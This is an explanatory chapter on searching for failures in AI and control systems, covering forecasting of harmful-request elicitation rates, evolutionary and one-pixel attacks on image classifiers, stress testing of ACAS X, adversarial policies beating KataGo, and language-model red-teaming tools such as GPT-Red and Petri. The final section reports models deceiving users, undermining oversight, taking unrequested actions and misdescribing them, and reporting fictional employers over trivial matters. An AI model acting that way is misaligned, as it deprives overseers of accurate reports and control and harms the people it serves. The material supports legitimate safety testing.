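In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose the fitted line gives a highest probability of 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by a third each time, to 2.67 among 10,000 requests and 1.78 among 100,000, or a probability of about 1.7%. A request with that probability would produce the behaviour after about 60 attempts on average, although no request in the test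 had a probability close to that.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but occasional large misses raised the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

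To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, so they did not count answers that gave the same information in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and checked them for a key term. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

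The forecasts depend on two assumptions. The first is that the straight line continues beyond the data, which is hard to check from ten points. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, while a widely used model receives billions of requests. The second is that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Past usage may be a reasonable guide to what ordinary users will request, but people trying to misuse a model change their requests when the first ones fail.

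## Genetic and other evolutionary search

A *genetic algorithm* searches for failures by trial and error. It keeps a collection of inputs, favours those with the lowest safety margins, and combines and alters them at random to produce new ones. It needs only a score for each run, so engineers can use it on simulators and other systems that supply no gradients.

### One generation by hand

A basic genetic algorithm works as follows:

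1. Choose an *encoding*, which writes each input as a list of values that the algorithm can split up and change.
2. Draw a first *population* of inputs, usually at random.
3. Run the system on each input and compute its *fitness*. In falsification, a lower safety margin means a fitter input.
4. *Select* parents, favouring the fitter inputs.
5. Build each child by *crossover*, taking some values from one parent and the rest from the other.
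6. *Mutate* the child by changing some of its values at random.
7. Stop if a child is a counterexample or the search budget has run out. Otherwise, form a new population from the children and perhaps the best parents, and return to step 3.

For the two-neuron network with c = 1.98, the encoding is just the pair (x₁, x₂). Suppose the first population has four members:

| Input | Margin h | Selected as a parent? |
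|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.7) | 0.68 | yes |
| (−0.1, 0.9) | 1.18 | yes |
| (−0.5, 0.1) | 1.98 | no |
| (−0.8, −0.3) | 1.98 | no |

Crossover takes x₁ from the first parent and x₂ from the second, which gives a child at (0.6, 0.9) with a margin of 0.48, lower than either parent's. A mutation then adds 0.4 to x₁, which moves the child to (1.0, 0.9) and lowers its margin to −0.02. This is a counterexample, and finding it took five runs if the algorithm tested the child only after mutating it. The gradient search stalled at (−0.5, 0.1), but this search does not, because selection discards that point.

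The mutation was somewhat lucky. If mutations add a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the algorithm moves any value outside the square back to the edge, about one in six mutations of x₁ would turn (0.6, 0.9) into a failure. Most of these overshoot and are moved back to the edge, where the failures happen to be. If a mutation instead replaced x₁ with a random value between −1 and 1, only one in 200 would produce a failure.

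Crossover helped because, in that part of the square, h = 1.98 − x₁ − |x₂|, so a child that takes a good value of x₁ from one parent and a good value of x₂ from the other benefits from both. In many failures, the variables don't contribute independently like this. For example, if a car crashes only when a pedestrian steps out just as the sun blinds the camera, crossover can easily separate the values that produce those two conditions.

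The score can include more than the margin. Corso and colleagues describe a score for finding the most likely failure. It equals the margin for a safe input and −p(x) for a failing input x, where p is the operating distribution. Every failure then ranks ahead of every safe input, and likelier failures rank ahead of less likely ones. If inputs follow a bell curve centred on (0, 0), this score favours moves from (1.0, 0.9) along the edge towards (0.99, 0), the likeliest failure. Corso and colleagues also mention a 2019 method by Qin and colleagues that penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws.

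### Evolved images

The encoding can matter more than the rest of the algorithm. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images to make a network as confident as possible in a chosen label. Its main target was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

They first stored three numbers for each pixel of a 256 × 256 image, 196,608 in all, and mutated each number separately. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the categories was 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. They then encoded each image as a small network that calculates a pixel's colour from its position. One mutation could change the whole image, and this encoding easily produced symmetrical or repeating patterns. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

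People could not recognise the objects in most of these images, although Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures. Some looked like television static and others like abstract patterns. Once people knew the label, they could sometimes see a connection. For example, the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its labels, so the region for "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph of one. To get that label, an image only needs the features that distinguish starfish from the other categories.

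Some failures were shared by more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the images for 231 of the 1,000 categories had an average confidence of at least 90%.

These images violate a different property from the one adversarial attacks usually test. Roughly, the property is that the classifier never gives a confident label to an image that shows nothing recognisable, and a person has to judge whether an image shows anything recognisable. A search limited to tiny changes around a photograph would not find these images, because they are far from any photograph.

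Nguyen and colleagues also produced unrecognisable images that reached 99.99% confidence by following the gradient. Their pixel-by-pixel evolution reached much lower confidence in most categories. A gradient gives a direction for changing every pixel value at once, while a mutation is a random change that yields only a single score. Evolution is therefore at a large disadvantage when there are many inputs and a useful gradient is available.

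### Changing one pixel

Evolutionary search is better suited than gradient-based search to an attack that may change only one pixel, but by any amount. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas here the attacker makes a large one and must also choose which pixel to change. A 32 × 32 colour image allows about 17 billion combinations of pixel and colour.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched them with *differential evolution*. Each candidate is a list of five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The search starts with 400 candidates. To make a new one, it picks three others, a, b and c, at random and computes

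new candidate = a + 0.5 × (b − c).

Each new candidate competes with one particular member of the population and replaces it if fitter. This slows the spread of a good candidate through the population, so the search keeps several possibilities open for longer. The step sizes depend on the differences between candidates, so they shrink as the population gathers around a promising pixel.

On CIFAR-10's original test images, the attack changed the labels of 22.6% to 35.2% of the images that three networks had labelled correctly. The better-known figures of 63.5% to 72.9% come from a test on another version of the dataset, which includes distorted images, and that test also included images the networks already mislabelled. Successful attacks in that test took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 runs of the network. That many runs is feasible for an image classifier that takes a fraction of a second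 per run, but not for a flight simulator that takes minutes.

Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random changes to single pixels. On one network, random search succeeded on 49.7% of images and differential evolution on 68.7%. On another, random search succeeded on 15.6% and differential evolution on 63.5%, so guiding the search mattered much more. But they give the random search's budget as both 100 tries per image and 80,000 evaluations. If it was 100, much of the difference may come from differential evolution's larger number of tries.

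Evolutionary search is most useful when an assessor cannot see the weights, when the simulator has no usable derivatives, or when the inputs include discrete choices. A test of a driving system might vary the weather, the number of pedestrians and the side of the road each one appears from. There is no gradient between "rain" and "fog", but a mutation can swap one for the other. The search still needs a margin to guide it, and if every safe run has the same margin, it is no better than random guessing.

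### Other searches that need only a score

*Simulated annealing* keeps one input instead of a population. At each step, it tries a random change and accepts it if the margin falls. If the margin rises by Δ, it accepts the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", falls during the search. A change that raises the margin by 0.2 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 0.2, but only about a one in 22,000 chance when T is 0.02. The search can therefore escape a poor region early on and settle in one region later. In the flat triangle where the gradient search stalled, annealing accepts every change, so it moves at random until it gets out.

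*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws each batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution. It ranks them by margin, moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones, and stretches it in the directions that have recently brought improvement. The method resembles the cross-entropy method, but is used to find the lowest margin rather than to estimate a probability. CMA-ES is good at following a narrow diagonal valley, where changing one variable at a time makes little progress. It is less suitable for unordered choices such as the weather, and the covariance matrix that describes the distribution's shape grows with the square of the number of variables. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, the matrix has about 9.4 million entries.

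*Bayesian optimisation* uses more computation to choose each test. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the margins seen so far, then runs the input with the best combination of low predicted margin and high uncertainty. The extra computation is worthwhile when each simulation takes minutes and only a few hundred runs are possible. The method usually works less well when each input has many variables, because a few hundred runs cover little of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

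A *surrogate* is a model that predicts the result of a test without running it. Searching the surrogate takes little time, but the search still has to choose among a vast number of possible inputs. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) presents OGAN, a program that uses a neural network to choose them. OGAN runs a small number of random tests and trains one network, the surrogate, to predict the margin from the input. It then trains a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into tests with a predicted margin of zero. OGAN runs one of these tests on the real system, adds the result to its data, and trains both networks again. If the surrogate's prediction was wrong, the new result corrects it in the region being searched. On benchmarks from the competition among falsification tools, OGAN performed about as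 well as the leading entrants.

### Cars and drones

Researchers have used evolutionary search to test driver-assistance systems for years. These systems combine several features, and each can work well alone but fail when another interferes. For example, cruise control may command the car to accelerate while emergency braking commands it to stop. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem et al., 2018), cited in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), searched for these conflicts. A many-objective search gives each input several separate scores instead of adding them together, so an input that comes close to causing one kind of conflict can survive even if it doesn't help find the others.

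Later searches cover more of the vehicle's surroundings. *GARL* (2023) describes a search that varied the weather and the starting positions of moving objects to test pedestrian detection in Baidu's Apollo driving software. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looks for routes on which a ship steers an unstable path, and lists earlier work on robots and automated warehouses.

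Genetic algorithms have produced large collections of test roads for self-driving cars. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) used 32,580 such roads from three generators. One generator, AmbieGen, gives each road two scores and keeps it unless another road is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Another, Frenetic, encodes a road by its curvature, so a mutation makes a bend sharper or gentler. Roads encoded this way can still cross themselves, and Frenetic's developers later released a version that produces fewer such roads.

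Tools in the 2026 competition had to put existing tests in an order that reveals failures early, which saves simulation time when engineers retest a system after a change. Only one tool entered. On average, it reached the first failure in 62% less simulation time than a random order, but it produced an order for only 5,941 of 41,600 test suites. Aryan and colleagues calculated the average from those suites alone, so it is little evidence of how the tool would perform on the rest.

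The drone competitions give a better comparison of search methods. Each tool places box-shaped obstacles in a 70-by-40-metre area, trying to make a drone running the PX4-Avoidance software fly within 1.5 metres of one. A pass closer than 0.25 metres earns the most points. The organisers divide the points by the flight time and by the square of the number of obstacles, so a near miss with one box scores four times as much as an equally close one with two, if the flights take the same time. Each tool could run 200 simulations in 2024 and 100 in 2025 and 2026. With a population of 20, 100 simulations allow only five generations.

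The overall winner in 2025, the tool described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), sampled obstacle positions at random instead of evolving them, within limits based on how the drone plans its route. The planner tends to keep the drone pointing towards its goal, so the tool placed a first box across the route, off-centre, to make the drone pass round the box's nearer end. It placed a second box at a right angle to the first, where the drone would meet it when turning back towards the goal. A simplified simulator tested each layout first, and only the promising ones went to the full simulator.

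*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) later recalculated the competition scores for three missions. Evolv-1, which uses evolutionary algorithms (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, 2025, *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*), beat the random sampler at causing failures on two of the three. On the other it scored 1.08 against the sampler's 9.30, so it ranked lower overall. Another general-purpose search, which varies the size, position and rotation of obstacles (*OptObstacles at the SBFT 2025 Tool*, 2025), came last. Three missions are too few to rank the methods in general, but the results suggest that knowing how a system works can help more than a sophisticated search when the budget is only 100 runs.

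Tests also need to be repeated, because the same drone test can turn out differently from one simulation to the next, and a search that keeps the lowest margin it has seen will tend to keep tests that scored low by chance. The organisers therefore simulate each test three times and average the results. In 2025, PALM submitted tests that it had identified as dangerous, but only 40 of the 60 that the organisers evaluated were dangerous on average.

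A surrogate model can help a search cover more test cases when simulation time is limited. Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), a set of slides on the winning tool, estimates that 1,000 fitness evaluations take about 100 hours in the full simulator, 1.5 hours in the simplified one, and 65 seconds with a neural network. Shrinah and colleagues trained the network on 2,716 simulations of a single straight flight. For a new mission, they rotated and shifted the obstacle layout to match that flight, used the network to reject layouts it predicted were safe, and simulated the rest. Of 900 simulations, 375 (42%) brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with 265 (10%) of the 2,716 training simulations.

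The comparison leaves out the training simulations. With them included, the method found 640 dangerous cases in 3,616 runs, or 18%. The surrogate is therefore more useful if engineers reuse it on many missions, but its accuracy varies between them. Its typical error was 0.71 metres on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once and 1.46 metres on one that crosses it three times, which is almost as large as the 1.5-metre threshold that the network is supposed to predict.

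### Keeping many different failures

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with near-copies of the best input. This doesn't matter if the goal is to find any counterexample, but an assessor who receives 50 versions of the same crash has learned about only one weakness. The most extreme crash may also be no more informative than a mild one with the same cause.

*Quality-diversity search* looks for the best input of each kind. Its best-known algorithm is *MAP-Elites*, which Nguyen and colleagues used to evolve images for all 1,000 categories in a single run. For a driving system, the assessor might choose two features, such as the car's speed and the sharpness of the bend, and divide each into ranges. This makes a grid of cells called a *feature map*. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

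1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its input.
2. Mutate the copy and run the system on it.
3. Find the cell that matches the copy's features.
4. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy has a lower margin than the current occupant.

A fast run on a gentle bend is compared only with other fast runs on gentle bends, so it survives even if every slow run on a sharp bend has a lower margin. It can also lead to a failure elsewhere, because a mutated copy may land in another cell and replace the run there.

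For the two-neuron network with c = 1.98, let the features be x₁ and the size of x₂. After a long search, the lowest margins approach these values:

| x₁ | x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5 | x₂ nearer to −1 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 1.98 | 1.48 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The bottom row of the map shows failures for both small and large values of x₂, but the genetic algorithm returned only one counterexample, (1.0, 0.9), near a corner. An engineer who saw only that counterexample might fix the corner and miss the other failures. The upper rows contain no failures, but on a real system that could also mean that the search hadn't done enough runs there.

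Filling a map takes many simulations. A ten-by-ten grid has 100 cells, so a budget of 100 simulations allows only one run per cell. DeepHyperion-UAV, which searches this way, entered the 2024 drone competition. In Shrinah and colleagues' recalculation, 14 of its 32 directly scored tests were dangerous. But it submitted only 34 tests for the three missions, while the highest-scoring entrant, a learned generator called WOGAN-UAV, submitted 181.

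The choice of features determines which failures count as different. The drone competition now scores the variety of the obstacle layouts separately from the variety of the flights. In the 2026 scoring, Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied layouts of four tools on all three missions, but ranked third or fourth for varied flights. On one mission, its layouts scored 32.76 for variety, compared with 4.74 for the tool TLQD, while its flights scored 2.41, compared with 39.62 for TLQD. Small boxes in many different places may have caused much the same swerve. A map based on what the drone does would show this repetition, but the search would have to run each test to learn which cell it belongs in.

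There is also a trade-off between variety and severity. On that mission, 19 of the 20 tests from Shrinah and colleagues' method were dangerous, compared with 10 of TLQD's 20. The organisers raised the weight of variety in the overall ranking from a quarter in 2025 to half in 2026. An assessor who wants to know how many separate faults a system has would probably prefer 10 dangerous flights of different kinds to 19 similar ones.

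### Language models that propose tests

Mutation changes a test's numbers without regard to what they mean, whereas a language model can base a test on the requirement and a description of the system. If the requirement is that a car must stay below a certain speed, the language model can propose full throttle and no braking straight away, but a genetic algorithm has to discover this from the margins. In a typical setup, a program runs the proposed test, adds the input and its margin to the model's prompt, and requests another test. The language model replaces selection, crossover and mutation by choosing which earlier tests to build on and how to change them.

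Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' results suggest that this can reduce the number of simulations needed. However, benchmarks like theirs are public, and a language model's training data may include descriptions of them, so an unpublished system would be a stricter test. A language model may also keep proposing the failures that people usually write about. Random mutation doesn't have this bias, which is a reason to combine it with a language model.

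A language model can also score tests instead of writing them. Shrinah and colleagues describe SaFliTe, a program by Zhu and colleagues in which a language model reads a safety objective and the system's current state and predicts how interesting a test will be. This can help when a requirement is easy to state in words but hard to turn into a margin. However, a search that tries thousands of inputs is likely to find some that the language model scores wrongly.

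The same problem arises when the system under test is a language model. Researchers can evolve prompts by having one model reword and combine them while another scores the tested model's answers. They can also keep a feature map of topics and styles so that the prompts don't all rely on the same trick. Some of the highest-scoring prompts may exploit the scoring model's mistakes, so people need to read the answers before counting them as failures.

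## Failures that unfold over time

The searches described so far mostly treat a test as one list of values and score it when the run is over, but many failures develop step by step. A car may pull out because another driver signalled a turn, and that driver may then change their mind. A chatbot may agree in its tenth answer to something it refused in its first. To find such failures, the searcher has to find a sequence of events, but can choose each event based on the effects of the earlier ones.

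### Counting the sequences

If a simulation has k possible disturbances at each of T steps, it has kᵀ possible sequences of disturbances. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a car turning left onto a two-lane road. Every 0.18 seconds, another vehicle can do one of seven things: drive normally, speed up or slow down (moderately or sharply), switch its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. Five seconds contain about 28 steps, so one other vehicle has 7²⁸ possible sequences, or about 4.6 × 10²³. Trying them all at a million simulations per second would take about 15 billion years. With four other vehicles, the number of possible sequences exceeds 10⁹⁴.

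Random sampling does badly here because most disturbances are rare. In this simulation, the other vehicle drives normally at 97.6% of steps, so about half of all five-second runs contain no disturbance. Sharp acceleration has a probability of 0.1% per step, so a crash that required it at three particular steps and normal driving at the rest would occur about once in two billion random runs.

The number of sequences overstates the difficulty, because many of them lead to the same situation. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer describe each vehicle by its position, speed, lane and turn signal, rounded to 900 possible states, so two vehicles have only 810,000 joint states. Their program works backwards from the collisions to find v(s), the probability of an eventual failure from state s:

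v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′), summed over the disturbances x,

where s′ is the state that x leads to. A collision has v = 1 and a safe ending has v = 0. If the program then picks each disturbance with probability p(x | s)v(s′)/v(s), every run ends in a failure, and the failures occur in the same proportions as in real use. This is the ideal proposal for importance sampling, built one step at a time.

Five vehicles have about 590 trillion joint states, too many to list, so Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer solved the problem for pairs of vehicles and trained a network to combine the results. Some simulators don't expose their state, so the searcher has to learn from complete runs which disturbances lead towards failure.

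### An adversary with a reward

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in full, turns the search into a *Markov decision process*. This is a standard model of repeated choice, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the agent is an adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the simulator, which contains the system under test, determines what happens next. The adversary tries to maximise its total reward over the run, which has three parts:

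- at every step, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus R, which may be zero;
- at the end of a run that does not fail, a penalty of −d, where d is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the first part adds up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. All failures get the same bonus regardless of severity, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. Before the adversary has found any failure, the penalty guides its search as a safety margin would.

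The two-neuron network with c = 1.98 can show how the parts interact. Suppose its input starts at (0, 0) and a run lasts up to six steps. At each step, x₁ stays where it is with probability 0.899, receives a small push of 0.25 with probability 0.1, or receives a hard push of 0.5 with probability 0.001. The run fails if x₁ reaches 1. There are 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six choices. With no bonus and a penalty of 100 times the lowest margin, four of the possible runs score as follows:

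| Disturbances | Sum of log-probabilities | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| six steps with no push | −0.6 | −198 | −198.6 |
| three small pushes, then none | −7.2 | −48 | −55.2 |
| two hard pushes (failure) | −13.8 | 0 | −13.8 |
| four small pushes (failure) | −9.2 | 0 | −9.2 |

Two hard pushes cause a failure sooner, but four small ones are 100 times as likely and score higher. Without the penalty's factor of 100, the run with no pushes would score −2.6, better than any failure, so the adversary would learn to do nothing. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require a large enough gap between the bonus and the penalty.

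### Monte Carlo tree search

Lee and colleagues solve this decision problem with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends more of its runs on openings that have worked well so far. The tree's root is the start of the simulation, and each branch is a disturbance that the search has tried from that point. Every run has four stages:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, follow existing branches, choosing at each point the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this disturbance in earlier runs, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to this point, and c sets how much the search explores.
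2. *Expansion.* On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. *Rollout.* Finish the run with disturbances drawn at random from the operating distribution.
4. *Update.* Use the rewards from the run to revise Q for every branch it followed.

Suppose the search has tried two disturbances from the same point, the first 40 times with an average reward of −110 and the second 5 times with an average of −150. With c = 100, their values are about −79 and −63, so the search tries the second again despite its worse average. Its bonus shrinks with each try, so if the results stay poor, the search returns to the first.

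When there are very many possible disturbances, a search that always tried a new one would never learn which were good. Lee and colleagues therefore allow a new branch at a point only while it has fewer than kNᵅ branches, where N is the number of visits to that point and k and α are settings. With k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point has about 25 branches after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000.

The adversary can choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, without seeing or setting the disturbances directly. A *seed* is the generator's starting number, and the same seed always produces the same random events. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that an aircraft simulator combines complicated models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the adversary chooses seeds instead of controlling each part. To return to an earlier point in the tree, the search restarts the simulation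 and replays the seeds that led there. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated events, so the search cannot improve a disturbance by adjusting it slightly.

### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The researchers had only a compiled version of the software, and its internal state was hidden. They counted a near mid-air collision, as defined earlier, as a failure.

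The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs per encounter and up to 50 one-second steps per run. The starting positions came from a statistical model of US radar data, weighted towards encounters likely to end in a near-collision. The simulated sensors were perfect, and the pilots always obeyed instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

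The search found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters. In another 100 encounters, with three aircraft heading for the same point and 1,000 runs each, it found them in 25. The starts were dangerous and the adversary was designed to cause a collision, so these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison with equal computing time for both methods, plain Monte Carlo sampling found no near-collisions.

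Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its first instruction but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other. In some three-aircraft cases, all three received the same instruction and closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

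Other failures required a pilot to swerve suddenly towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider these even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots get a warning about nearby traffic before any instruction, which the simulator did not include. The "most likely failure" is the most likely only according to the model of disturbances, so an engineer has to check whether that model represents the behaviour involved accurately.

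The same search can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other stayed safe. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these runs, which came from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39, which came from 22. Counting starting positions shows the difference more clearly, since runs from the same start may be nearly identical. ACAS X was also safer in much larger random simulations, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions, but those simulations do not identify the situations in which it does worse. In one such situation, aircraft were climbing or descending fast, and ACAS X, which alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, left too little time.

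### Beating a superhuman Go program

An adversary can also be another player. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo using only legal moves.

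The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, but when the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running the network on arbitrary positions, but not access to its weights or gradients. The adversary began with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo.

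The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then forbade early passes and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

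A Go program's search is measured in *visits*, the number of passes it makes down the search tree for each move. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits. The ring strategy won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the strategy took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

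Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. Its strategy is also simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The trained adversary was less successful against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

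### The defended versions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little. But after further training against the new version, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they repeated a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the updated KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a rule for judging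 groups that fails on large rings.

New adversaries beat every version:

| Program | Adversary's win rate | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo from 2022, undefended | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo from May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo from December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo from May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
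| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Each row involves a different adversary, so the table does not rank the defences. More search still helped the December 2023 version. The adversary that beat it in 65% of games won only 27% when that version used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

All the attacks in the table capture a ring. The rings differ slightly in shape, but human players find them equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

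The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause of the weakness. The researchers now suspect *self-play*, in which a program trains against copies of itself.

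Self-play would explain how KataGo can be so strong and still have this weakness. A copy of KataGo does not build rings to trap its opponent, so training did little to teach KataGo how to judge them. Good human players rarely built them either. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. KataGo almost never lost this way to its usual opponents, but it almost always lost to an opponent who knew the trick. Strong average performance is therefore good evidence of how a system handles the situations included in the average, but weak evidence of how it will handle an opponent who looks for others. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go should be one of the easier domains for building a robust system, because it has clear rules, few possible moves at each turn and programs far above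 human level.

### Auditing language models in conversation

A similar adversary can attack a language model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained by self-play against several language models, which learn to resist it at the same time. One of its tasks is prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions that an attacker has planted. The researchers took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the eight others. Some failed, so the attacker had learned weaknesses specific to each model. An assessor therefore can't rely on old attacks to test a new model.

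Other tools skip the training and give a language model written instructions to act as the adversary. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher writes a *seed instruction* (unrelated to the random seeds above), a short description of a situation to explore, such as an AI agent that discovers wrongdoing at the company where it works. An *auditor* model then plays the user and simulates the rest of the target model's environment. It writes the target's instructions, sends messages, and invents software tools and their results. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, as a tree search does. Finally, a *judge* model scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other behaviours, so people can read the worst cases first.

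Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. According to Anthropic's summary, it drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models also tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing, more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act. Some tried this even when the company had only put sugar in its sweets or released clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than weighing the harm.

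Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seed instructions to 181. Two auditors ran each one, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. It took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the three judges, so it scored its own transcripts too.

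Petri is now in its third version. Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

Unlike adaptive stress testing, Petri has no model of how likely each event is. Nobody has a probability distribution over everything that users and software might send to a language model, so a transcript can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur. *Petri 2.0* warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on how many of the seed instructions could provoke the behaviour. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

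The results depend heavily on the judge, but neither Anthropic's first announcement nor *Petri 2.0* gives the judge's error rate. Even a low rate would matter when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless transcripts and a model misbehaved in 3 of 362, the judge would raise about seven false alarms, more than twice the number of real failures. People can catch these by reading the flagged transcripts, but they are unlikely to notice a failure that the judge scored as harmless. Using three judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

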